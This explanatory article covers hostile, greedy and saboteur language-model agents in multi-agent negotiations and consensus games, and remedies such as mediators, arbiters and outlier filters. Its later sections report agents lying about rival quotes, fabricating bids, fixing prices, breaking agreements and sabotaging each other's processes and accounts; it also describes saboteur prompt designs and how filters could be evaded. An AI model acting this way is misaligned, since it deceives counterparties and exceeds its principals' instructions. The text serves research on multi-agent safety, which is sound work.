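# Toxic and malicious agents in negotiations between language-model agents, and the use of warnings, sanctions and arbitration against them

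## How language-model agents negotiate and what counts as toxic or malicious

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over many steps. It reads messages, writes replies and triggers actions in other software. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or firm it represents. When principals' interests differ, their agents can negotiate, exchanging offers and arguments in ordinary language until they settle or give up.

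In *MAESTRO*, Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein describe two mobile operators that share one base station. One runs an application for premium users and requests 100 megabits per second (Mbps). The other serves basic users, wants to keep its costs down and requests 20 Mbps. A central program called Maestro, which the network's owner runs, detects the conflict, then opens and mediates a negotiation between the two operators' agents. The agents settle on 50 Mbps, and the network allocates radio capacity to match.

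Similar bargaining is reaching commerce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let agents trade its employees' belongings without human help. In October 2026 it was asking law firms how insistent an agent should be on a user's behalf and how far it should trust other agents, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, which cites the Financial Times. Answering either question well requires distinguishing hard bargaining from hostility.

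### One round, step by step

Before the talks begin, each agent receives a prompt, the written instruction that sets its task. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses detailed prompts for a game in which six parties negotiate over a fictional coastal sports complex. The five issues include the government grant, wildlife protection and compensation for neighbouring cities. Each party has a private score sheet that assigns points to each option, up to 100 for its ideal package. The prompt also contains an acceptance threshold, the lowest score at which the party prefers a deal to no deal. The developer, Eventix, needs 55 points, the ministry that would pay the grant needs 65, and the neighbouring cities need only 31. The rules forbid disclosing the numbers.

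A deal is possible only if the buyer's maximum price is at least as high as the seller's minimum. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the technology company Cognizant's account of its own demonstration, a traveller's agent has a private maximum of $1,000 and the seller has a private minimum of $910. Any price in between is better for both than no sale.

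In Maestro, an agent makes a proposal by sending a value and a written justification. The mediator answers each round by summarising all the demands and encouraging agreement. *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025) includes the record of one such round, in which the agents' goals are 50 and 100 Mbps. The first proposes 50, and the second concedes at once by proposing 75. The mediator has a range of 62 to 70 from an optimisation program and suggests 65, with a sentence explaining why this is fair to both sides. In the next round, each agent either accepts that figure or proposes another and gives its reasons.

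An agent's stated justification deserves some suspicion because it is written separately from the agent's private reasoning. In the sports-complex game, an agent first uses a secret scratchpad to add up scores and guess what the others prefer, then writes a public answer of two or three sentences. Only the public answer enters the shared history, and the next speaker sees the six most recent entries.

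Designs also differ in the rule that ends the talks. In *SoCRATES* (2026), a simulation of two-party disputes, the party prompt lets an agent declare an impasse, but it may declare a final agreement only after the other side has explicitly accepted the exact terms. In *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), a marketplace for network capacity designed as a successor to Maestro, talks stop once every party accepts the same numbered offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues allow 24 turns, after which Eventix submits one last package, which passes if it clears the thresholds of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry. Under a unanimity rule, any single participant can block a deal that a five-out-of-six rule might let through.

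Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, define a negotiation by its set of agents, each agent's private valuation, a fixed list of message types (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose), a turn order and a stopping condition. It may end without a deal. They add that the two common standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, govern how messages travel but do not guarantee the quality of the bargain. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note that natural language is prone to ambiguity, which the formal languages of older agent systems were meant to reduce. For example, an agent that writes "we could live with about 60" may or may not have made an offer.

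### Rudeness, stubbornness, greed and sabotage

Negotiations go wrong in several ways that are easy to lump together.

A toxic agent is highly disagreeable and manipulative towards the other agents, whether or not it wants a deal. This behaviour may come from a persona prompt, an instruction that gives the model a personality. In their Maestro experiments, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues define the "toxic" persona as extreme disagreement combined with attempts to manipulate. A toxic agent may also be rude, but rudeness concerns only wording. The low-cost operator's agent might call its rival's managers thieves and still propose a sensible 50 Mbps.

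An agent can disagree stubbornly and still be honest. An honest agent pursues its principal's interests within the rules, and sometimes those interests require it to refuse. If the low-cost operator loses money above 45 Mbps, its agent should reject offers of 50 and 48 Mbps and let the talks fail. Software can easily misclassify such refusals as hostile. Agoran computes a trust score for each agent's decision and deducts 0.05 if the agent picks a different offer from the mediator's, whatever its reasons, so even honest disagreement carries a small penalty.

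Greed is a matter of weights. A greedy agent wants a deal but gives its own score far more weight than anyone else's. The premium operator's agent, for instance, could accept 50 Mbps but holds out for 95 as long as the other side seems likely to yield. Abdelnabi and colleagues model an agent as choosing, among the packages above its own threshold, the package π that maximises

f(π) = wᵢSᵢ(π) + Σⱼ wⱼŜⱼ(π)

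where Sᵢ is the agent's own score, Ŝⱼ is its estimate of another party's score (the true figure being private), and the w's are weights. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than it gives any other party's. For a greedy agent, wᵢ dwarfs all the rest. The model never sees these weights. The researchers put them into words instead, permitting the greedy agent any negotiation tactic but warning it not to ruin the deal.

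A malicious agent, or saboteur, aims to prevent a good agreement or to harm another party. In the same game, the saboteur gets more than 100 points if there is no deal, and no package can give it more than 100, so no concession can win its consent. It needs one other party to refuse as well, and its instructions suggest isolating somebody. For example, it might push for a package that gives the neighbouring cities no compensation, an issue worth 60 of their 100 points, and improves the terms for everyone else. If the cities walk away, the project fails and the saboteur succeeds. When the researchers name a target in advance, they give that party's score a negative weight.

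Nothing in this list ties an agent's intent to its tone. One greedy agent in the game plays the Green Alliance, an environmental group. It opens its public message with "I appreciate everyone's efforts in finding a balanced solution", then offers flexibility on the grant, the jobs and the compensation in return for the strongest environmental option. Those three issues are worth nothing on its score sheet. The package it proposes gives the Alliance the full 100 points and gives Eventix 35, when Eventix needs 55. The message reads like a courteous trade, and only the score sheets, which the other agents cannot see, show how lopsided it is. Saboteurs can be just as smooth, and the prompt for attacking a named target includes the advice to be "subtle and manipulative". An agent that writes "No. 45 is our limit, stop asking" may be telling the truth.

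An agent's behavior over several rounds is somewhat more revealing than its wording. An honest agent should accept an offer that meets its threshold if it sees no better deal within reach. A greedy agent may hold out for more, and a saboteur will raise a new objection. But thresholds are private, so an observer has to infer which kind of agent it is watching, and a single refusal could come from any of the three.

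### Why a promise in plain language does not bind

Cooperation can also collapse without any hostile agent. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two operators have agreed to hold back heavy downloads at the evening peak, so that cooperating means holding back and defecting means not bothering. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with the first operator's listed first:

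| | Second operator cooperates | Second operator defects |
|---|---|---|
| First operator cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First operator defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two operators each start with 1 unit, and cooperating means giving up that unit so that the other receives 2. If the second operator cooperates, the first ends up with 3 units by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first ends up with 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each operator therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect they end up with 1 unit each instead of the 2 they would have if both cooperated.

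Agents might exchange promises before they act. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and Tewolde and colleagues list it among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma. Promises don't change the payoffs, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff faces the same choice after making or receiving one as it did before. This argument covers only a single encounter. If the two agents will meet again, or if others will hear about the defection, breaking a promise can lower an agent's later payoffs. A particular model might also keep its promises regardless, but its counterpart would be relying on that model's habits, with nothing to enforce the promises.

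The base-station deal avoids this problem because the network itself applies the agreed throughput, so the deal does not depend on either operator keeping a promise. Cognizant's demonstration works on the same principle. Conversations between the agents produce only informational prices, and a conventional program creates the binding offer from sealed bids. These mechanisms take over once the parties have agreed on terms, so they do not stop an agent from extracting lopsided terms or blocking an agreement altogether.

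### Where a system can step in

Whoever runs the negotiation can detect a hostile agent from its messages and conduct, sanction it with a warning or a penalty, or make the deal binding so that an agent gains nothing by defecting. How well each remedy works depends on the problem. A filter for abusive language catches insults but misses an agent that sabotages the negotiation politely. It may also flag a blunt but honest agent (a false positive), and a penalty could push that agent into a deal its principal was right to refuse. Binding contracts restrain a defector whatever its tone, but they do nothing about an agent that prefers no deal to every possible contract. To deal with that agent, the system has to penalize obstruction or take away the agent's power to block a deal.

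Two kinds of third party appear in these designs. An arbiter judges the agents' conduct and can warn or penalise them. A mediator proposes a compromise, or acts for the agents that delegate their decisions to it, without judging guilt. Agoran keeps the jobs apart. Its mediator recommends one offer from a short list that an optimisation program has computed. A separate judicial agent examines the messages for toxicity and manipulation, and it can issue a warning, a fine that temporarily reduces the offender's influence, or a credit for constructive behaviour. (Cognizant's "arbiter" is something else again: it checks bids and computes a price, and it judges nobody's behaviour.)

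Mediators also differ in how much they intervene. The prompts in *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for evaluating mediating agents, distinguish facilitative mediation, which structures the conversation without proposing a solution, from evaluative mediation, where the mediator assesses the issues and offers opinions. A mediator that proposes 65 Mbps goes beyond facilitation. Parties can also influence its proposal by exaggerating. If it split the difference between 100 and 20 Mbps, it would propose 60. The low-cost operator could lower that to 50 by claiming to want nothing, a false claim that an arbiter would be responsible for detecting.

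### Agreement, fairness and total welfare

How much harm a hostile agent does depends on how harm is measured. One measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Another is total welfare, the sum of what all parties get, which Albayaydh and Zhao express as an efficiency ratio, the achieved sum divided by the largest possible sum. Fairness concerns how the parties divide the gains and has several definitions. One is envy-freeness, which holds when no agent would rather have another's share. Individual rationality is a weaker condition that requires only that nobody ends up worse off than with no deal.

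For Cognizant's travel package, the buyer will pay at most $1,000 and the seller will accept no less than $910, which leaves $90 to share. The program's price of $955 gives each side $45. A price of $999 would give the seller $89 and the buyer $1. Both prices count as agreements, produce the same total gain, and leave each party better off than no sale, yet few people would call them equally fair.

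When a deal covers several issues, its terms can also change the parties' total score. In the sports-complex game, if the environmental option moves from the middle one to the strongest, Eventix loses 7 points, the ministry gains 5, the Green Alliance gains 30, and the neighbouring cities' score stays the same. A package with the middle option might therefore meet every threshold and still give those four parties 28 fewer points in total than the same package with the strongest option. Consensus, the proposal on which the agents' positions settle, can thus be unfair, wasteful or both. A greedy agent may take most of the gains without changing the agreement rate, and a study that counted only signed deals would record no harm.

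## How a greedy or hostile agent changes the terms of a deal

A hostile agent can change the terms of a deal without preventing it. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues measured this effect in November 2024 with the two mobile operators' agents. The cost agent wanted low throughput at the shared base station, the quality agent wanted the highest throughput possible, and each knew the other's goal. The researchers treated about 50 Mbps as a fair compromise. They removed the mediator and all safeguards, so the outcome depended only on the two agents, both running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

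Each agent received one of five persona prompts: normal, agreeable, disagreeable, vulnerable or toxic. A normal agent negotiates ethically and logically, and an agreeable one does the same but tends to go along with the other side. A disagreeable agent often disagrees. A vulnerable agent yields to other people's opinions and is easy to manipulate. Every pairing played 50 games of at most five rounds.

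| Cost agent | Quality agent | Mean throughput (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 55 |
| Agreeable | Disagreeable | 64 |
| Vulnerable | Disagreeable | 72 |
| Vulnerable | Toxic | 100 |
| Normal | Toxic | 83 |
| Disagreeable | Toxic | 51 |
| Disagreeable | Disagreeable | 52 to 57 |
| Toxic | Toxic | No cooperation |

A normal cost agent ended up, on average, 28 Mbps further from its goal when its opponent was toxic instead of normal. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual games in this pairing varied widely, but even if their standard deviation was 40 Mbps, the standard error of a 50-game average (the typical gap between that average and the one a very long experiment would give) would be less than 6 Mbps. The difference is also larger than the agents' ordinary error. In a separate test without hostile personas, their final figures missed the optimum computed by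 a conventional algorithm by 8 Mbps on average.

The experiment never paired a toxic cost agent with a normal quality agent, so it is unclear whether a toxic cost agent would lower throughput as much as a toxic quality agent raises it. Even two normal agents settled on a throughput slightly above the middle.

### Why stubborn pairs did well

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues considered the exchanges between two disagreeable agents the healthiest. Their game-theoretic explanation is that the agents combine minimax reasoning (choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad) with something close to a subgame perfect equilibrium (a pair of plans that remain each side's best choice at every stage). They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one fits the averages. The figure moves towards the firmer agent, slightly when an agreeable agent meets a disagreeable one and much more when a vulnerable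 agent does. When both agents are equally firm, it settles at the midpoint. Neither tries to manipulate the other, so the talks don't collapse as they do between two toxic agents.

Firmness also helped against a toxic opponent. The disagreeable cost agent held the average to 51 Mbps, while the normal one let it rise to 83. But results varied widely around 51, because the disagreeable agent still gave in to high values in many games. The researchers also recorded each agent's last figure whether or not the pair had agreed, so an agent stuck at 20 and another stuck at 80 would produce a fair-looking average of 50 without a deal.

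Stubborn agents slow negotiations down. Two normal agents finished in about 7 seconds, and pairs with an agreeable or vulnerable member took no more than 10. The remaining pairs, including the one with two disagreeable agents, took 20 to 40 seconds and sometimes failed to agree. That delay is trivial for a contract between firms, but it could be a problem for a network that has to reassign capacity in real time.

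### One greedy party among six

When only two parties negotiate, any firmness by one comes at the other's expense. In the sports-complex game, a hostile agent can play several parties off against each other. The game's five issues combine into 720 possible deals, and Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 55 that would pass.

Compromising and greedy agents differ only in how heavily they weight their own scores. If the talks fail, both receive their threshold score, so any package above the threshold is better for them than no deal. The saboteur has the same weights as a greedy agent but prefers failed talks to every package.

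GPT-4, a model released in 2023, followed instructions to act greedily or as a saboteur without seeing the other agents' scores. In the greedy role, it proposed packages that raised its own score but still left the group with a fairly high average. As a saboteur, it proposed packages that were good for itself and bad for the group. The older GPT-3.5 failed to do this, which suggests that a model needs some skill to be effectively greedy.

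The researchers ran each version of the game about 20 times with random speaking orders. (A success rate of 81% is impossible with exactly 20 runs, so the number must have varied slightly.) When all six parties were compromising, 81% of final packages passed. The rate was lower in every version with a greedy or malicious party, but 20 runs leave a lot of room for luck. For a success rate p over n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives about 9 percentage points at 81% and 11 at 57%, and the standard error of the difference between them is √(9² + 11²), or about 14. The same calculation for each version gives:

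| Version of the game | Success rate | Drop from 81% (points) | Standard error of the drop | Drop ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Greedy proposer (Eventix) | 27% | 54 | 13 | 4.1 |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 16 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Saboteur without a set target | 63% | 18 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Saboteur with a named target | 58% | 23 | 14 | 1.6 |

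Statisticians usually want a drop to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. Only the drop with the greedy proposer exceeds that threshold, and it does so by a wide margin. The four smaller drops average 20 points when pooled, which is right at two standard errors. Hostile parties without the proposer's role may well do some damage, but the experiment is too small to show how much or which kind does more.

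Other results from the same game suggest caution about blaming malice when talks fail. When GPT-3.5 agents, which were honest but less capable, replaced the parties that benefit from the project, success fell to 62%, about the same as with a saboteur. An innocuous change to the prompt, asking every agent to work out its score for each earlier offer before speaking, did more harm, cutting success among compromising GPT-4 agents from 81% to 45%.

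Eventix is so dangerous when greedy because, as the proposer, it writes the final package and can ask for more than the other parties' thresholds allow. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an outsider might secretly prompt the proposer to be greedy, or that the proposer might act cooperatively only to fool a moderator. Greedy parties in other roles have to rely on persuasion. Some succeeded, and Eventix's final package gave them too much, which left the other parties, or even Eventix itself, worse off.

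A saboteur that chose its own victim often proposed packages that most parties plainly opposed, and the others tended to repeat the majority's view and carry on. A saboteur with a named victim did better when its preferences matched those of Eventix and the ministry, because it could form a coalition with the two parties whose consent was essential. The victim then scored less in the final deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using moderators to detect and penalise saboteurs, but they did not build one.

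### A proposer that barely needs the others

All this assumes that conversation decides the result. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by having Eventix's agent propose a final package alone, given only the game's description and its own scores. With GPT-4o Mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024, the agent succeeded in 90% of ten runs after a single call and in 80% when it could reconsider over six calls. Six GPT-4o Mini agents talking to each other also reached 80%.

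The description includes the environmental group's fears for dolphins and sea lions and the neighbouring cities' wish for compensation. A capable model can guess from this that permanent ecological damage and zero compensation will not pass, and choose something in between. But the finding depends on the prompt. Under a longer set of reasoning instructions, the lone GPT-4o Mini agent succeeded in only 30% of runs, against 70% for the group, while the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in every run, both alone and in a group.

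García and colleagues also found that the parties never vote. The program counts a party as accepting whenever the package meets that party's threshold, so the saboteur cannot stall or persuade the cities to reject a deal that suits them. It can only influence the agent that writes the final package, and that agent has little need to take its input into account. This may explain why saboteurs had so little measurable effect, and it means the game understates what they could do where parties can refuse.

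The team also fixed errors in the game's evaluation code, which raised the number of acceptable packages from 55 to 77 out of 720. Of these, 62 are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other package would improve one party's score without lowering another's. Once the parties are choosing among acceptable packages, a greedy agent that raises its own score therefore almost always lowers someone else's.

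The reproduction then ran each hostile version ten times. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parties gain equally and approaches 1 when one party takes everything.

| Version | GPT-4o Mini: success | GPT-4o Mini: Gini | Qwen 2.5 32B: success | Qwen 2.5 32B: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 70% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.12 |
| One greedy agent | 0% | 0.27 | 30% | 0.19 |
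| Saboteur without a set target | 90% | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Saboteur with a named target | 70% | 0.13 | 90% | 0.13 |

For each model, a gap as wide as the one between the compromising and greedy versions would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. García and colleagues do not state which party was greedy, but a greedy Eventix would produce a collapse this steep. The saboteurs, by contrast, barely changed either measure. The Gini figures describe the final packages proposed, most of which failed in the greedy version, so they measure how unequal the demands were more than how the parties fared.

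The original study's finding about a greedy proposer therefore holds up, but its evidence that saboteurs prevent deals does not. The harm to a named victim is still an open question, because the Gini coefficient measures inequality without regard to who gets what. A saboteur could badly hurt its chosen victim without changing the coefficient, which would stay the same if, for example, the cities and the environmental group swapped scores.

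### Hard bargaining is not the same as abuse

Maestro's toxic persona combines refusal with manipulation, so we can't tell which of the two produced its 28 Mbps. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, come closer to separating hard bargaining from abusive language. They gave GPT-4-turbo agents ten personalities, each high or low on one of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agents played 1,000 games in which they divided $100 and 500 in which they divided apples, bananas and crepes. If they hadn't reached a deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

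In Noh and Chang's negotiations over $100, agents low in agreeableness failed to reach a deal more often than most, and they closed no deals with other hard bargainers. When they did reach a deal, they took more money than any other agents. Against highly agreeable agents, they averaged $67 when they made the first offer and $59 when they started as the responder. But agreeable agents earned more overall in the mixed population because they closed more deals.

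The advantage shrank when the players had several items to trade. One player valued apples at $1, bananas at $2 and crepes at $3, and the other valued them in the reverse order. If they split the ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes evenly, each gets $30. If each takes all of their favourite item and half the bananas, each gets $40. Agreement rose from 64.3% in the single-issue games to 89.0% in these games, and highly agreeable agents were good at finding the efficient trades. Maestro's agents argued over a single number, the setting where a hard bargainer gains most, so a toxic agent may gain less when negotiating a contract with several issues.

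Agents that used more abusive language did not necessarily bargain better. Noh and Chang scored the agents' messages with Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxic language. Agents with low conscientiousness or high neuroticism scored highest for toxicity. In the $100 games, they were also among those that disagreeable opponents exploited most easily.

Of the 130 multi-issue games that reached the last round, 64 ended in a refusal. An agent that cares only about money should accept any offer above zero at that point, because refusing leaves it with nothing. Noh and Chang suggest that this spite might protect people from exploitation by such agents, although it also destroys deals that would have left both sides better off.

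Agents showed the same kind of refusal in a much larger competition in 2026. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes the tournament, which Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT and Johns Hopkins University organised. Entrants from more than 40 countries designed agents, which met in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value for itself.

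This looks like the opposite of Maestro's result, in which a normal agent conceded heavily to a toxic one. The models and scenarios differ, so no single cause is certain, but the opponents' willingness to walk away is a likely factor. Maestro's normal cost agent tended to keep conceding, whereas opponents in the tournament left, so the ruthless agent's demands hurt its own results.

However, a warm agent can behave much like a greedy one. Another successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above everything else and then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could. It closed deals, claimed value for itself, and left its counterparts with a good impression.

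Rudeness also prolongs debates, even when no money is at stake. *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, December 2025) simulated debates in which two agents took opposing sides of a controversial question, such as whether museums should be free. In the treatment groups, one randomly chosen agent had a toxic persona. A debate ended when one agent declared itself convinced or when a moderator agent judged that the two agreed.

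Without a toxic agent, debates averaged 9.40 arguments over 162 runs. A mildly toxic agent, sarcastic and smug, raised the average to 11.30 over 158 runs, and a moderately toxic one, rude and belittling, raised it to 11.75 over 160. These increases of 20% and 25% equal roughly 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, and neither is plausibly due to chance. Mangold noticed that the civil agents spent their extra turns restating arguments and calming things down. The heavily abusive version produced too few usable debates because the model's safety filters often blocked the insults. The agents had no payoffs to divide, so the simulation measures delay but cannot show who would have gained more in a bargain.

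### Do agents turn hostile without instructions?

In most of the experiments so far, someone told the agent to misbehave. Research from 2026 with newer models suggests that agents can also misbehave without being told to, so even a firm that writes decent prompts may need to worry about its own agents as well as other people's.

Lying is the best-documented example. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in negotiations adapted from business-school courses, such as a job offer or a licensing contract. Each agent had a private payoff function and fallback if the talks failed. To qualify, a model had to show that it would walk away when no deal was acceptable to both sides. The agents did not need a hostile persona to lie. The lie rate was about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 32% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates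 in the single digits or low double digits. These figures rely on a judge's reading of the transcripts, and people bluff in such exercises too. Still, the models differ enough that a principal's choice of model partly determines how honest its agent will be.

An agent can directly change a price by lying about its other offers. Andon Labs, a company that tests models in simulated businesses, has models run a vending machine and deal with suppliers and rivals. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

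Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) summarises a similar simulation with 20 models, run by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and some shared a market with three others, whom they could email. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. The agents refused valid refund requests, invented company policies and fixed prices. Three agents named their cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed price and called the undercutting a "declaration of war".

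Agents broke agreements in later tests as well. When Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street, Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids and broke truces, but cautions that a simulation does not prove it would do the same in a live business.

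None of these agents had a toxic persona, but they were told to maximise profit for a year. That instruction puts all the weight on the agent's own score, which is how Abdelnabi and colleagues define greed. Training may matter as well. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that competitive training can teach agents to exploit others. Anderson notes that Anthropic traced Claude's lies, cartels and threats in the vending simulation partly to business-specific training and partly to training meant to help it resist adversarial agents.

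Anderson overstates the case in saying that these behaviours disappeared from Claude Opus 4.8 when Anthropic left that training out. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs, compared with 9 of 12 for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessor, perhaps because of ordinary mistakes rather than honesty. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model often left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower its prices when sales stopped.

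Agents can also turn on each other when no profit is at stake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a test inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real deployments. Three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. All three could change the same machine, and none knew at first that the others existed.

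Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. Each agent was trying to carry out its user's instruction and mistook the others' equally honest efforts for sabotage. In the terms used here, the agents started out honest and became malicious in their conduct, because each set out to harm another party's work.

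How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and counted a truce only if all three agents accepted a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. However, Mythos 5 and its earlier preview version sometimes locked out their rivals before negotiating, so the final outcomes understate how often they used force. The test covered only Anthropic's models, each facing copies of itself.

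Some of the truces were themselves bargains. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, helped choose the performance measures. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against appearing to shop for favourable metrics. The other two agents lost and politely gave up the tasks their users had set them.

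## How one malicious agent stops a group from agreeing

Saboteurs had few chances to block a deal under the rules of the sports-complex game, but they have more when the agents themselves have to agree on an answer.

Researchers study this with a consensus game. Each agent starts with a number. In every round, it proposes a number to the others with a written justification, reads their proposals, and may change its own. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number before time runs out. For example, agents that start at 12, 18, 31 and 40 could succeed by all settling on 18. The agents have no preferred outcome, so they have nothing to bargain over.

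Some players may be Byzantine, a computer science term for participants that may behave arbitrarily. A Byzantine agent might lie, stop responding, or follow the rules until breaking them would do the most harm. The term covers both malicious agents and agents that malfunction. They can keep the group from ever finishing, which engineers call a loss of liveness, or lead it to settle on a bad value, such as a number that no honest agent started with.

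*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) describes hundreds of these games. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and proposed whole numbers from 0 to 50. A game ended early if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

Only about 42% of the 600 games without a Byzantine agent ended in a valid consensus. Groups had 4, 8 or 16 agents, and the larger ones did worse. The 14B model did much better than the 8B. Honest agents also agreed more slowly and less often when their prompts warned of possible saboteurs.

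Berdoz and colleagues then put eight honest 14B agents in groups where Byzantine agents made up as much as a third of the members. The success rate fell quickly as they added Byzantine agents. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely settled on a bad number.

The saboteurs could not impersonate anyone, block messages or tell different agents different things. The eight honest agents always made up at least two thirds of the group, so they could have ended any game by themselves. If each had adopted the median of the proposed numbers, they would all have agreed after one round. The saboteurs could stall the group only because of how the honest agents responded to them.

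Newer models may reach agreement more often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), up to 36 agents had to agree on red or blue. Each earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if it chose the other, and nothing without a consensus. Older open-weight models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which played under fewer of the conditions, agreed in 129 of 180. In a second experiment, described in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, agents had no preference between two options, and the strongest of ten models could coordinate groups of up to about 1,000. Neither experiment included a saboteur, so they show only that the 42% baseline is too pessimistic for stronger models.

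### What the 3f + 1 bound guarantees

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when a group can agree despite traitors. In their scenario, a commander sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

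Three generals cannot reliably agree on the commander's order if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who really heard "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by giving them different orders.

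Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, agreement despite f arbitrary faults requires at least 3f + 1 participants, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. This bound applies when messages are unsigned, because a traitor can misreport what somebody else said. Lamport and colleagues found a solution for any number of traitors when messages carry signatures that cannot be forged.

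This guarantee does not carry over to language-model agents, even when their group is large enough. The theorem proves that a suitable procedure exists, and it assumes that every loyal general follows it exactly. A prompted model is given a goal and some advice, then generates a proposal based on the conversation. Nothing makes it count the reports or follow the majority, and it may respond differently to the same messages at different times.

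Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, measured this gap with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The bound allows up to seven saboteurs with that many honest agents. But with six saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in none of 30 games, and allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 did not help.

Adding a simple filter, written in ordinary code, raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Before an agent saw the latest proposals, the filter deleted the highest and lowest numbers, as many at each end as there were saboteurs. It also worked when it was set for six saboteurs and there were only four, two or none, which is useful because a defender rarely knows the true number.

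This test favoured the filter because the saboteurs were told to push towards the extremes, which are the numbers it removes, and did not know it existed. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. In a real negotiation, an extreme figure may also be an honest party's true limit, and deleting it would decide the dispute against that party.

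### Does a trained saboteur do more harm?

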